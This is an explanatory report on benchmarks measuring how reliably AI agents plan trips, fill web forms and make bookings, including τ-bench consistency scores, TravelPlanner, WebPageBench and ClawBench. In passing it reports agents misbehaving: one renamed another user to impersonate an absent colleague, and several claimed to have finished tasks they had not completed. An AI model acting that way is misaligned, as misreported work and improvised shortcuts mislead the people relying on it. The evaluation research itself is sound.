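- Safety, in the study's narrow sense, combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the breach is. It does not cover deliberate attacks.

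The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### How consistent the agents were

For each task, let p be the share of runs that succeed. The task's outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the mean over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when success and failure are equally common. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². With four successes in five runs, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.6², or 0.36. Three successes in five give only 0.04. Five failures in five score 1, just like five successes, so an agent that never manages to book anything is perfectly consistent.

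Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains that the February version mistakenly used a slightly different variance, which set the score of every task with mixed results to zero. The old scores are still useful because they give the share of tasks on which all five runs ended the same way. In Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the score for that model, released in October 2024, corresponds to 11 of the 26 airline tasks. In Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the score for a model released 14 months later and set to reason at length corresponds to 14 tasks. The most consistent of the 13 models in the older table, on Princeton's *Benchmark*, reached 20.

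The newest airline figures seem to come from three runs per task, although the paper describes five. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a success rate of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (three runs of 26 tasks). Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes in 130 gives that rate. The 20.5% in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the 60.3% in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* also fit 78 attempts but not 130. The figures for Google's models, from Princeton's *Provider*, fit three runs too.

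With three runs, a task with mixed results always scores 1/9, so the number of mixed tasks can be calculated from the published scores. The number of tasks the agent solved every time can also be calculated, to within a narrow range. The last two columns below show both numbers.

| Model | Released | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks solved in every run (of 26) | Tasks with mixed results |
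|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1–3 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 12–15 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 59.0% | 0.73 | 10–12 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 12–13 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 18–19 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 18–19 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 19 | 4 |

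Claude 3 Haiku is nearly as consistent as GPT-5.2, but mostly because it keeps failing. It failed 16 to 18 of the 26 tasks in every run. GPT-5.5 has a similar consistency score but failed only two or three tasks in every run, so it would be far more useful to a traveller.

Three runs can make an agent look more dependable than it is. An agent that gets a task right 80% of the time will still succeed three times in a row about half the time. Even the best models in the table may therefore reliably solve fewer than 18 or 19 tasks.

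The study's combined consistency score gives equal weight to how much the agent's outcomes, its actions, and its costs and use of resources vary from run to run. The agents tended to use the same mix of actions but in a different order. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for the mix and 0.82 for the order. Such differences matter to a company that has to audit its agent's work, but a traveller hardly cares whether the agent checked O'Hare or Midway first. Rabanser and colleagues accept that some users will want to leave actions out of the score.

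### Reworded requests and broken tools

The robustness score for each kind of change is the agent's success rate under that change divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. The main results use paraphrases that imitate careless typing, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. GPT-5.5's success rate on the airline tasks did not fall. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.84, meaning its success rate fell from 82% to about 69%. Claude 3 Haiku had a perfect score, but that means little because it normally succeeds only one time in five.

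The agent may not be to blame for all of the loss. In τ-bench, the paraphrased instruction goes to the simulated customer, who may misread it before talking to the agent. Some paraphrases also change the meaning. In one of the paper's samples, from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results, a traveller who does not want insurance asks the agent to "skip any add-ons like insurance". An agent could reasonably take that to rule out a paid aisle seat as well.

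Tool failures hurt agents' performance much less than reworded requests did. A program wrapped around the tools simulated a failure in one call in five, most often a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests. Most agents' scores stayed close to 1. Rabanser and colleagues find this difference counterintuitive.

The published procedure suggests a simpler explanation, which is that few failures reached the agents. In the paper's pseudocode, the wrapper retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The failure reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which happens 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time. Since the wrapper interferes with one call in five, the agent sees a failure in about 2% of its calls. In a task with twelve calls, the agent would see no failures in more than three runs in four.

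The simulation also leaves out the risk of a double purchase. When a simulated call fails permanently, the tool has never run, so the agent can always safely try again. With a real airline, the first payment may have gone through even though the call failed.

For the third kind of change, the researchers renamed data fields, rewrote times such as "14:00:00" as "2:00 PM" and wrapped the tools' output in an extra layer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was unaffected. GPT-5.5 scored 0.92 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.89, but with so few tasks, these differences may be due to chance. These format changes are small compared with a redesigned website, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested only a limited part of what agents encounter in use.

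### Whether an agent can tell that it has failed

An agent's stated confidence could help a traveller decide which bookings to check, but only if it has two separate qualities. One is calibration, which means that the agent succeeds in, for example, 80% of the tasks for which it claims 80% confidence. To score calibration, the researchers group tasks by stated confidence, measure the gap in each group between the average confidence and the actual success rate, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1.

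Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, and random ratings score 0.5. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every booking and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the traveller identify the wrong bookings.

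| Model | Calibration | Discrimination | Runs without a rule violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.33 | 0.41 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.67 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.53 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.57 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.81 | 0.52 | 97% |

Calibration has clearly improved, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies have trained models to be less overconfident. The paper's plots show that agents on the airline tasks were heavily overconfident. If nearly all of the calibration gap is overconfidence, an agent's average stated confidence is roughly its success rate plus the gap. That is about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku, 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for GPT-5.5. These figures barely differ, so the newer OpenAI models look better calibrated mainly because they succeed more often, not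 because they state lower confidence. By the same calculation, average stated confidence for Gemini 3.5 Flash was close to 100%.

According to the paper, discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks. GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 fits that trend, but Gemini 3.5 Flash, released a month later, does hardly better than guessing. The researchers also calculated how the success rate would change if each agent skipped the tasks it was least sure of. For most models, skipping tasks at random would have worked about as well. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had a modest ability to identify their own failures.

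An agent that asked for approval only when it was unsure would therefore let many of its wrong bookings through. The test was easier in one way than a real purchase, because the agent gave its rating after finishing the task, when it could look back over the whole conversation. To protect a traveller's money, it would have to recognise the problem before paying.

### Broken rules and wrong amounts

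To measure safety, the researchers had GPT-4o check the record of each run for violations. On the airline tasks, violations include changing a booking without the customer's consent, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping the identity check, and giving in to a customer who pushes for an exception. This method catches some errors that τ-bench's own scoring misses, such as a skipped identity check.

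The newer models broke far fewer rules. GPT-5.5 had no violations in 94% of its runs, compared with 36% for Claude 3 Haiku. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund, as Princeton's *Key Findings* also notes.

The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the airline figures look worse. Each run with a violation gets a weight based on its worst violation: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. GPT-5.5's average weight was 0.6, above medium, but it broke rules in only about one run in sixteen, so that average comes from only a few runs.

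All of these figures depend on GPT-4o's judgment. As an agent, GPT-4o had failed more than half of the original airline tasks, so it may well have missed some wrong charges or flagged correct ones. Reading a finished record is easier than serving a customer, but the judge still has to work out the right amount. Rabanser and colleagues list using a model as judge among the study's weaknesses and leave human review for later work.

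### Has reliability lagged behind capability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents have become much more capable but only slightly more reliable. In *New Paper*, their AI as Normal Technology post about the February version, they describe "only modest reliability gains" after nearly two years of rapid progress. The dashboard averages the two tests and shows success rates from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 models, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

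Comparing those two ranges exaggerates the lag. Claude 3 Haiku gets four out of five airline tasks wrong, but its overall reliability on them is still 0.70, because it fails consistently and loses little when conditions change. Later models can therefore improve on its reliability by at most 0.30. GPT-5.5, at 0.89, achieves about 60% of that possible gain, compared with about three quarters of the possible gain in success rate. By this measure, reliability on the airline tasks has lagged, but not by much.

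However, most of the gain in the overall score came from predictability. Consistency contributed much less, and robustness contributed nothing. The predictability score tends to rise with the success rate, and an agent that is always certain gets a higher one just by being right more often.

The most useful figure for a traveller is the number of tasks an agent solves every time. Of 26 tasks, Claude 3 Haiku solved at most three every time, while the models of 2026 solved 18 or 19. Many tasks that used to fail every time now work every time. The number of tasks that succeeded on some runs and failed on others changed much less, from seven to between four and six (roughly one task in five), and with so few tasks that difference could be chance.

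The researchers have a stronger case on open-ended tasks. According to Princeton's *Agent*, GPT-5.5's combined consistency score was 0.84 on the airline tasks but only 0.61 on GAIA. On the dashboard, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. Searching several websites for the cheapest nonstop flight is more like a GAIA task than like working at a service desk, but GAIA does not test whether an agent can buy anything. It was also hard to run fairly. Before publishing the final results, the researchers had to block three ways agents could get the answers, including copies of the test on public websites.

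Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability because current models are far from always being right. An agent that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, and it could truthfully claim complete confidence, so a separate measurement would be unnecessary. Short of that, two agents with the same success rate can behave very differently, as in the example of the two agents that succeed half the time.

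Their formula shows how close to the limit an agent has to be before the objection holds. If the average success rate is A, outcome consistency is at least (2A − 1)², which it equals when every task has the same chance of success. At 80% success, this minimum is 0.36, so agents with the same success rate can still differ widely in consistency. At 99%, it is 0.96, so measuring consistency adds almost no information beyond the success rate.

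The researchers also argue that models will stay far from the limit because people keep designing harder tests. This argument is weaker for bookings, since a nonstop flight to Chicago does not get harder to book as models improve. If agents reached 99% success on ordinary trips, their consistency would matter less and the possible damage from the remaining 1% would matter more.

The reliability an agent needs depends on its permissions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

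The results may not carry over to the agents people can buy. The study covers only two tests and uses a single scaffold for each, and the researchers warn that another scaffold could produce a different pattern. Removing randomness from the output may also have made some agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings where they succeed most often. None of the models is newer than May 2026, and the researchers had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 when they last described their updates. Pan and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply. A travel company that uses GPT-5.5 with its own booking tools would therefore need to test that setup repeatedly before relying on the Princeton scores.

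## Trip planning, web forms and office chores in closed test environments

A booking agent can make mistakes before it pays, while finding flights, fitting them to a budget or entering dates. Researchers study this work in closed test environments, which are simulated websites, offices and databases whose contents they control and where nobody spends real money. Some of these tests are closer to what a traveller's own agent would do than τ-bench, which simulates an airline desk.

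### A trip with a dozen conditions

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. Each request includes a departure city, dates and a budget, and harder ones add conditions such as a cuisine, a type of room or a ban on flights. The agent plans the trip but doesn't book anything. It has six tools for searching a frozen database, which includes 3.8 million flights, and at most 30 steps to produce a plan that names the transport, restaurants, sights and lodging for each day.

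GPT-4-Turbo first converts each plan into a fixed format, and scripts then score it against two lists of requirements. The first list contains the traveller's own conditions, including the budget, and the second contains eight "commonsense" rules that apply to every trip. For example, every flight and hotel must exist in the database, the traveller must have a bed every night, and they can't fly out and then drive their own car home. A plan passes only if it meets every requirement on both lists.

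GPT-4-Turbo passed on 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests, or about six trips. When the researchers chose the cities and gave it all the necessary information, it passed on 4.4%. In this easier setting, it satisfied 80.6% of the commonsense checks, but only 15.2% of its plans satisfied all eight. That is close to the 18% (0.806⁸) expected if each check independently had an 80.6% chance of passing.

The test is stricter than many travellers would be. A plan fails if it uses the same restaurant twice, and the researchers reset each budget based on the cost of a plan made by a person, which left little slack. Still, twenty graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, taking about 12 minutes per plan.

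Several of GPT-4-Turbo's errors would also spoil a simple flight booking. It searched for flights on the wrong dates, got no results and kept repeating the search. It gave the same flight number for the outbound and return flights. It reasoned that it should save money, then picked options that cost more than others. On three-day trips, which need two flight searches, it saved an average of only 0.7 flight results to its notes. The frozen database returned nothing for a wrong date, whereas a real airline would offer that day's flights.

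### Handing the conditions to a solver

A language model is good at understanding a request but poor at checking many conditions at once. Ordinary software has the opposite strengths. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification*, combined the two. The model turns the request into a list of steps in plain English and then turns each step into program code. The code looks up flights and hotels and passes the conditions to a constraint solver, a program that finds a combination satisfying all of them or proves that none exists. For the Chicago request, the solver would look for a flight f such that

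day(f) = Friday, stops(f) = 0, fare(f) + aisle fee(f) < 300

The model no longer has to remember the budget while it compares flights. It only has to write the condition down correctly.

| Method | 180 validation requests | 1,000 test requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, searching for itself | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, given all information | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| o1-preview, given all information | 10.0% | not tested |
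| Mistral Large with solver | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 with solver | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus with solver | 93.3% | 93.9% |

The solver helped far more than a better model did. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model Hao and colleagues tried, still failed nine in ten requests without the solver. But the comparison favours the solver method, because the researchers wrote three worked examples for TravelPlanner and tuned their instructions on its training requests. When they had another model reword all the instructions, GPT-4's score with the solver fell to 86.7%, still far above any model's score without a solver.

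The solver's guarantee covers only the conditions that the model wrote into the code. If the model leaves out the seat fee, the solver will return a flight that fits the budget without the fee but may exceed it once the fee is added. The guarantee also depends on the database, so if a fare is out of date, the guarantee applies to the old price. Time was a smaller problem, as the solver took 38 seconds on average for the validation requests it solved, and 1.3% of all requests ran past the 30-minute limit.

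When no flight meets the traveller's conditions, the agent should explain the conflict and ask what to change. If it drops a condition without asking, it may buy a ticket with a stop for someone who asked for a nonstop flight. Hao and colleagues tested a system on 39 impossible requests for international trips over Christmas 2023, some of which asked for nonstop flights where there were none. In this system, a solver identifies the conflicting conditions, and the language model suggests a change to a simulated traveller, who may refuse. Within ten rounds, the system found a workable trip in 78.6% of cases on average. The rate was 84.6% with travellers who would not give up nonstop flights and 59.0% with those who would not raise their budget.

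Without the solver, the average was 25.2%. That version had only one round to make suggestions, so the solver may not account for the whole difference.

### Newer scores, and needs that nobody mentions

Recent methods also reach high scores on TravelPlanner by having a program keep track of the conditions. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a trip into transport, lodging, meals and sights. A language model plans each part, given only the conditions relevant to that part, while a program tracks the shared budget and rejects combinations that exceed it. The method passed 91.67% of the validation requests when it gathered its own information and 94.44% when it received all the information in advance.

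Yuan and colleagues report a lead of 6.67 percentage points over the solver method, which scored 85% when they ran it themselves. Hao and colleagues had published 93.3% for it on the same 180 requests, so the lead may come from differences in setup. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports 52.65% on the test requests for a much smaller model with eight billion parameters, which is still many times GPT-4-Turbo's score.

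TravelPlanner's requests are tidier and more predictable than those people write, because its authors assembled them from a fixed set of conditions and had GPT-4 put them into words. *ChinaTravel* (Shao, 2026) reports that agents combining a model with symbolic software satisfied the constraints on 37.0% of requests written by people, about ten times the rate for models alone. On the same benchmark, Yuan and colleagues reached 84.95% on the easy requests and 68.84% on those written by people.

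A newer model doesn't necessarily plan much better trips. *TravelEval* (2026) found only marginal gains from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and only on some of its measures.

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on 533 solvable trips in an invented but consistent world of flights, hotels, cars and sights. GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the trips, and the median agent did so for 6.6%. GPT-5.6 passed most of the scoring categories on at least 86.7% of the tasks where each applied. The exception was the traveller's unstated needs, where it passed on only 46.3%.

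Each type of traveller in TREK, such as a family with children or a disabled person, has a fixed list of facilities that the plan must include. The agent has to infer these from the description of the traveller, and it must return a finished plan or a refusal without asking questions. An agent in real use could ask whether the traveller needs a step-free room. The low score is therefore partly due to the format, but it also shows that even a strong model often fails to anticipate needs that a human travel agent might think of. The Chicago request similarly doesn't mention luggage.

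### Copies of websites and a make-believe office

WebArena, which Zhou, Xu and colleagues released in 2023, covers administrative work more broadly. It has 812 tasks on working copies of common kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. The best GPT-4 agent in the original paper completed 14.4% of the tasks, compared with 78.2% for people. In January 2025, OpenAI reported 58.1% for the model behind Operator, its first browser agent.

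WorkArena, by Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024), tests agents on ServiceNow, software that large companies use to handle internal requests. The 33 kinds of task include filling in forms, filtering lists and ordering equipment from a catalogue. GPT-4o, the best model in the paper, completed 42.7% of tasks. The forms are reasonably similar to an airline's passenger details page, although an office worker can usually cancel a mistaken equipment order before it costs anything.

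In December 2024 Xu, Song and colleagues released TheAgentCompany, which simulates a small software company with shared files, a chat system and coworkers played by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully completed 24% of the 175 tasks. It finished about 30% of the programming tasks but none of the 15 administrative ones, even though most people would find office chores easier than programming. One likely reason is that AI companies have put much more effort into training models to write code. Fifteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that an agent's programming skill may not predict how well it books travel.

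Some agents got stuck in the file-sharing program on a welcome window that a person would have closed without thinking. One agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to consult, so it gave another user that colleague's name. A booking agent that took a similar shortcut might change a passenger's name to get past an error message. The best result rose to about 30% in 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

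Newer tests of similar work gave very different results in 2026. In April, *AutomationBench* (2026), which has agents carry out business workflows through software interfaces, reported a top score of 9.9% on its main measure, by Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6% with raw interfaces but 14.3% with a limited set of ready-made tools from the automation company Zapier, so part of the difficulty lay in the tools. The two models also had different strengths, as Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved.

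In August, GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 76.87%, on *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a test of planning for phone assistants. This is a weighted average in which tool use counts for half, so it isn't the share of whole jobs that the assistant would finish. AutomationBench's scores predate the strongest models now available. Scores depend so heavily on what each test requires that neither benchmark shows how likely an agent is to book a flight correctly.

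### Pages that move, interrupt or ignore a click

In most closed tests, the websites work perfectly, unlike real ones. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 149 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, including a shop, a restaurant reservation service and a ride-hailing service. It then repeated the tasks with one kind of disturbance at a time. The scores below show the share of checkpoints agents passed, averaged over eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They are not end-to-end success rates.

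| Change to the website | Agents' average score | Steps people needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 7.0 |
| Clutter and decoys in the page's code | 50% | 7.0 |
| Clicks and typing that fail at random | 46% | 10.3 |
| Elements moved, resized or rotated | 46% | 7.0 |
| Pop-up windows | 43% | 9.7 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% | 7.8 |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no notice | 26% | 7.7 |

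The human participants, who were computer science graduate students, passed every checkpoint under all seven conditions. When actions failed 35% of the time, they seem to have just tried again. At that failure rate, completing seven steps would take an average of about 10.8 attempts (7/0.65), close to the 10.3 they needed. The agents averaged between 49 and 80 steps even on the undisturbed sites.

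Performance dropped most when pages required double clicks. Few real websites require them, so the size of this drop is weak evidence of how often a booking would fail. It is more worrying that agents did badly even when the page explained the rule. Under both double-click conditions, about 96% of runs contained the same action at least twice in a row, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. An airline's seat map might have an equally unfamiliar rule, such as requiring users to select a seat and then confirm it in a separate panel. An agent that kept clicking the seat could finish the booking without reserving it.

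Pop-ups and failed clicks, which are much more common on real sites, lowered the average by 11 and 8 points respectively. The test applied each disturbance separately and at a single, moderate strength. A travel site could easily combine a cookie notice, a slow button and a hire-car offer on the same page.

An agent's reliability also depends on how it reads the page. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) gave small open models the same tasks on six versions of three websites, each imitating a different period of the web. Across these versions, Qwen-3 VL 8B scored 20% to 28% when it read the page's code, and 2.6% to 21.4% when it used screenshots with the clickable elements marked. People scored 97.1% on every version. These models are far weaker than the ones behind commercial agents, but the results suggest that a redesign can hurt an agent that works from images more than one that reads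 the page's code.

### Buying a train ticket on a mock website

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a complete booking. Its six mock websites, all in Russian, include sites for rail tickets and hotels. In one task, the agent must buy an economy ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg for one passenger. The website records an event whenever the agent selects a city, a date, a train or a fare, adds a ticket to the basket or submits a payment. Success requires seven matching events, so an agent that picks the wrong fare but gets the other six right scores zero.

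WebArena and many similar tests check only the end result. The event log also records the intermediate steps, which makes it easier to find where a booking went wrong.

Gemini 3.8 Flash with a scaffold called OpenManus completed 82.2% of the 152 tasks, the highest share among 24 combinations of model and scaffold. The same model completed 71.1% with a second scaffold and 57.2% with a third. GPT-5.6 Luna, however, did worse with OpenManus than with any other scaffold. A traveller therefore can't judge a booking product by its model alone.

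For the best combination, the results by type of page element were as follows:

| Main element of the task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Basket: adding, removing, changing quantities | 48 of 66 |
| Counters, such as the number of guests | 26 of 33 |
| Date pickers | 4 of 4 |
| Payment forms | 2 of 4 |
| Lists with suggestions as the agent types | 2 of 2 |

The figures for dates and payments come from too few tasks to show much. An agent that handled only half of all date pickers correctly would still get four out of four about once in 16 tries. The two failures on payment tasks don't prove that the agent mishandled the form, because a mistake at any earlier stage also fails the task. The results for baskets and counters rest on more evidence. About one in four or five of those tasks went wrong, although most people use these controls without difficulty.

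WebPageBench can also present the same task with different controls. The rail site has a pop-up calendar, the browser's own date field and a box for typing the date. Comparing these should eventually show whether agents find some date pickers harder than others, but the published results combine them all. An agent used to American websites could easily swap the day and month when typing a date, since 4 October is written 04.10 in Russia and 10/04 in the United States.

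Agents were often wrong about whether they had finished. With the OpenManus scaffold, GPT-5.6 Luna declared every task complete, but according to the log, it had completed only 59%. With the OpenHands scaffold, it claimed to have completed 63.8% and had completed 62.5%. Bai and colleagues found the same problem on their disturbed websites, where agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

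Agents can also make the opposite error, completing a task without reporting that they have finished. This happened in 18 of the 87 tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash completed with OpenHands. If the task is to buy a ticket, the traveller or the scaffold may start again and buy a second one. Checking the seller's record, as Duffel advises, would catch both kinds of error.

### How much of the Chicago booking these tests cover

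The planning results are encouraging for the Chicago trip. TravelPlanner tasks involve planning several days of transport, meals and lodging within one budget, while this traveller needs only one flight that meets a few conditions. With a solver or similar program to enforce those conditions, even 2024 models could probably have chosen the right flight from a complete and accurate list. But TravelPlanner has no fare rules, bag charges or seat fees, so it doesn't test whether an agent can work out the full price of a ticket with an aisle seat.

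WebPageBench covers the next stage, from choosing the date to submitting a payment. Its payment form accepts fake card details and isn't connected to a bank, so the agent never has to handle a declined card or a request for a code from the traveller's phone. Its websites also don't try to block automated visitors, and the price doesn't rise between the search and the checkout.

The tests also largely leave out the traveller. TREK and WebPageBench give the agent a complete request at the start, and neither measures whether the agent would ask for a missing departure city or get approval before paying. An agent could do well on both and still buy a ticket the traveller would have turned down if asked.

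## Booking and buying on live websites

Live travel sites have the obstacles that WebPageBench's mock rail site left out, such as fares that change and codes sent to the customer's phone. A site's owner can redesign a page, cover part of it with pop-ups or show different versions to different visitors. Buying often requires an account. Many sites also check whether a visitor is a program, for example with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easier for people than for software.

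Researchers can't repeat a live test exactly, because the site may have changed since the last attempt. They also can't easily test a purchase without making one. Running eight models once on each of 13 travel tasks could produce 104 real bookings that someone would have to cancel.

### Finding information on live sites

The first widely used live tests avoided this problem by asking agents to look up information. WebVoyager (2024) has 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Booking.com and Google Flights. A model that can read images judges each attempt from the agent's answer and the last 15 screenshots. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation* (Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the original agents' scores by site. With GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, the agent completed 57.1% of all tasks, but 32.6% on Booking.com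 and 51.6% on Google Flights. With GPT-4o, it completed 55.5% overall, 43.9% on Booking.com and 28.6% on Google Flights.

AssistantBench, also from 2024, has 214 tasks that require research on the open web, and software scores the answers. If the Chicago trip were one of these tasks, an agent could complete it by correctly reporting the lowest fare, without buying a ticket.

Online-Mind2Web followed in 2025, with 300 tasks on 136 popular sites, judged by both people and a model. Xue, Qi and colleagues introduced it in *An Illusion of Progress?*, where they re-tested agents with high reported scores and concluded that those scores had been too optimistic. Results also depend heavily on the test. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) ran one small agent on both sets, leaving out tasks that no agent could complete on their network. It succeeded on 69.2% of the WebVoyager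 tasks and 26.1% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. Different models judged the two sets, so stricter judging may explain part of the gap.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies both WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web as read-only. High scores on them would show that an agent can find a flight, but not that it can buy one.

### BookingArena: up to the purchase

BookingArena, a test by Logeswaran and colleagues, comes closer to an actual booking. It has six tasks on each of 20 live sites, including Google Flights, Kayak, Airbnb and Hilton. About two thirds of the sites mainly sell lodging. The agent has to end on the right page, often the page of one particular listing, with the right dates and other details filled in, but it doesn't pay. A script moves the dates forward so that the tasks don't expire.

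A model first breaks each request into conditions, such as the city, the arrival date and the number of guests. Easy tasks have about four conditions and hard ones about seven. GPT-4o then looks at the last screenshot and the page's web address and decides which conditions the agent met. An agent that meets m of n conditions scores m/n, and the task counts as a success only if m = n.

| Agent | Conditions met | Whole tasks | Whole tasks on Google Flights |
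|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's model (March 2025) | 68.7% | 33.0% | 40.0% |
| Logeswaran and colleagues' own small model | 60.2% | 29.9% | 0% |
| UI-TARS | 53.6% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| Claude Computer Use (October 2024) | 48.7% | 16.8% | 16.7% |
| Browser Use | 45.3% | 18.8% | 0% |

The gap between the first two columns of figures comes from nearly correct bookings. Operator often chose a date one day off, such as 14 May instead of 15 May. On Booking.com it met more than half of the conditions but completed none of the tasks. Most of these near misses would be as useless to a traveller as a complete failure, and more dangerous, because a wrong date is easy to overlook.

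The researchers' own model entered the location correctly in 79% of the tasks that specified one, the departure date in 56% and the number of guests in 25%. They suggest that agents do worse on conditions they reach later, because these depend on earlier steps.

The averages are less exact than they look, because some attempts must be missing from the count. Each site has six tasks, so every success rate should be a multiple of one sixth, but Operator's is not on nine of the 20 sites. Its 40% on Google Flights, for example, fits two successes in five. The paper gives no reason for the missing attempts. All of the commercial agents in the table date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are not a guide to current products.

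### ClawBench: catching the order on its way out

Zhang and colleagues released ClawBench in April 2026. It has 153 tasks on 144 live platforms, and nearly all of them require write actions, such as ordering food, reserving a service, applying for a flat or requesting an insurance quote. Volunteers listed websites they regularly used and proposed tasks for those sites.

The researchers tested purchases without making them by blocking the final request, which is the message containing the order that a browser sends to a site when a customer clicks the last button. For each task, a person first carried out the whole job, and the researchers recorded the final request's destination, type and required fields. During an agent's run, software attached to the browser compared every outgoing request with this description, saved the one that matched and blocked it before it reached the site. Earlier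 requests went through as usual, so the agent dealt with the real pages, logins and checks. In the 153 human runs, the software blocked every final request that the person reached and never blocked an ordinary page load.

The saved request is also good evidence because it contains what the agent would have ordered. It doesn't show what would have happened next, such as a declined card or a last-second fare increase.

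Each agent worked for an invented customer, with an email account, personal details and a fake credit card. Its instructions gave it full authority and told it not to ask for confirmation. The researchers left out tasks that required a phone code or identity document, and payments they could not safely intercept. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each run by comparing the agent's video, screenshots, web traffic, messages and clicks with those from the human run. An agent could take a different route if it reached an equivalent result.

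| Model | All 153 tasks | Travel (13 tasks) | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 3 | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 4 | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 0 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 4 | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 1 | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 2 | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 1 | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 0 | $0.11 |

The best model failed two tasks in three. All eight models failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks, and no task was solved by all eight. Results varied widely by category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 62% of the shopping tasks but none of the eight job applications. On travel, the eight models together succeeded in 15 of 104 attempts (14%), slightly below their overall 18%. There were only 13 travel tasks, and each model apparently attempted each one once, so the travel ranking means little. A more detailed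 table in the paper also lists two travel successes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of three, and two for Gemini 3 Flash instead of four.

GPT-5.4's score is weak evidence of how well it can use a website. In at least half of its runs it sent no request to any site, and its typical run had four tool calls. It ended 85 of its 153 runs itself. Zhang and colleagues list refusals on safety grounds among the causes of failure in general, and giving an agent somebody's password, card and full authority could well prompt one. All eight models used the same scaffold, OpenClaw, and GPT-5.4 might have done better with another.

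An agent can pass a ClawBench task without placing the order. The eight models passed 215 of their 1,224 runs, but the software intercepted a final request in only 111 runs, some of which failed. In at least 104 passes, nearly half, the agent never sent the request that would have completed the task. The judge's instructions allow for some of these cases. For example, an agent passes if it completes every step up to one that needs a verified phone number. This is fair to the agent, but the customer would still have to finish the job, so ClawBench's success rate is higher than the rate at which agents finish tasks end to end.

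### Why the runs failed

Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs and labelled the causes. Some runs had more than one.

| What went wrong | Runs |
|---|---|
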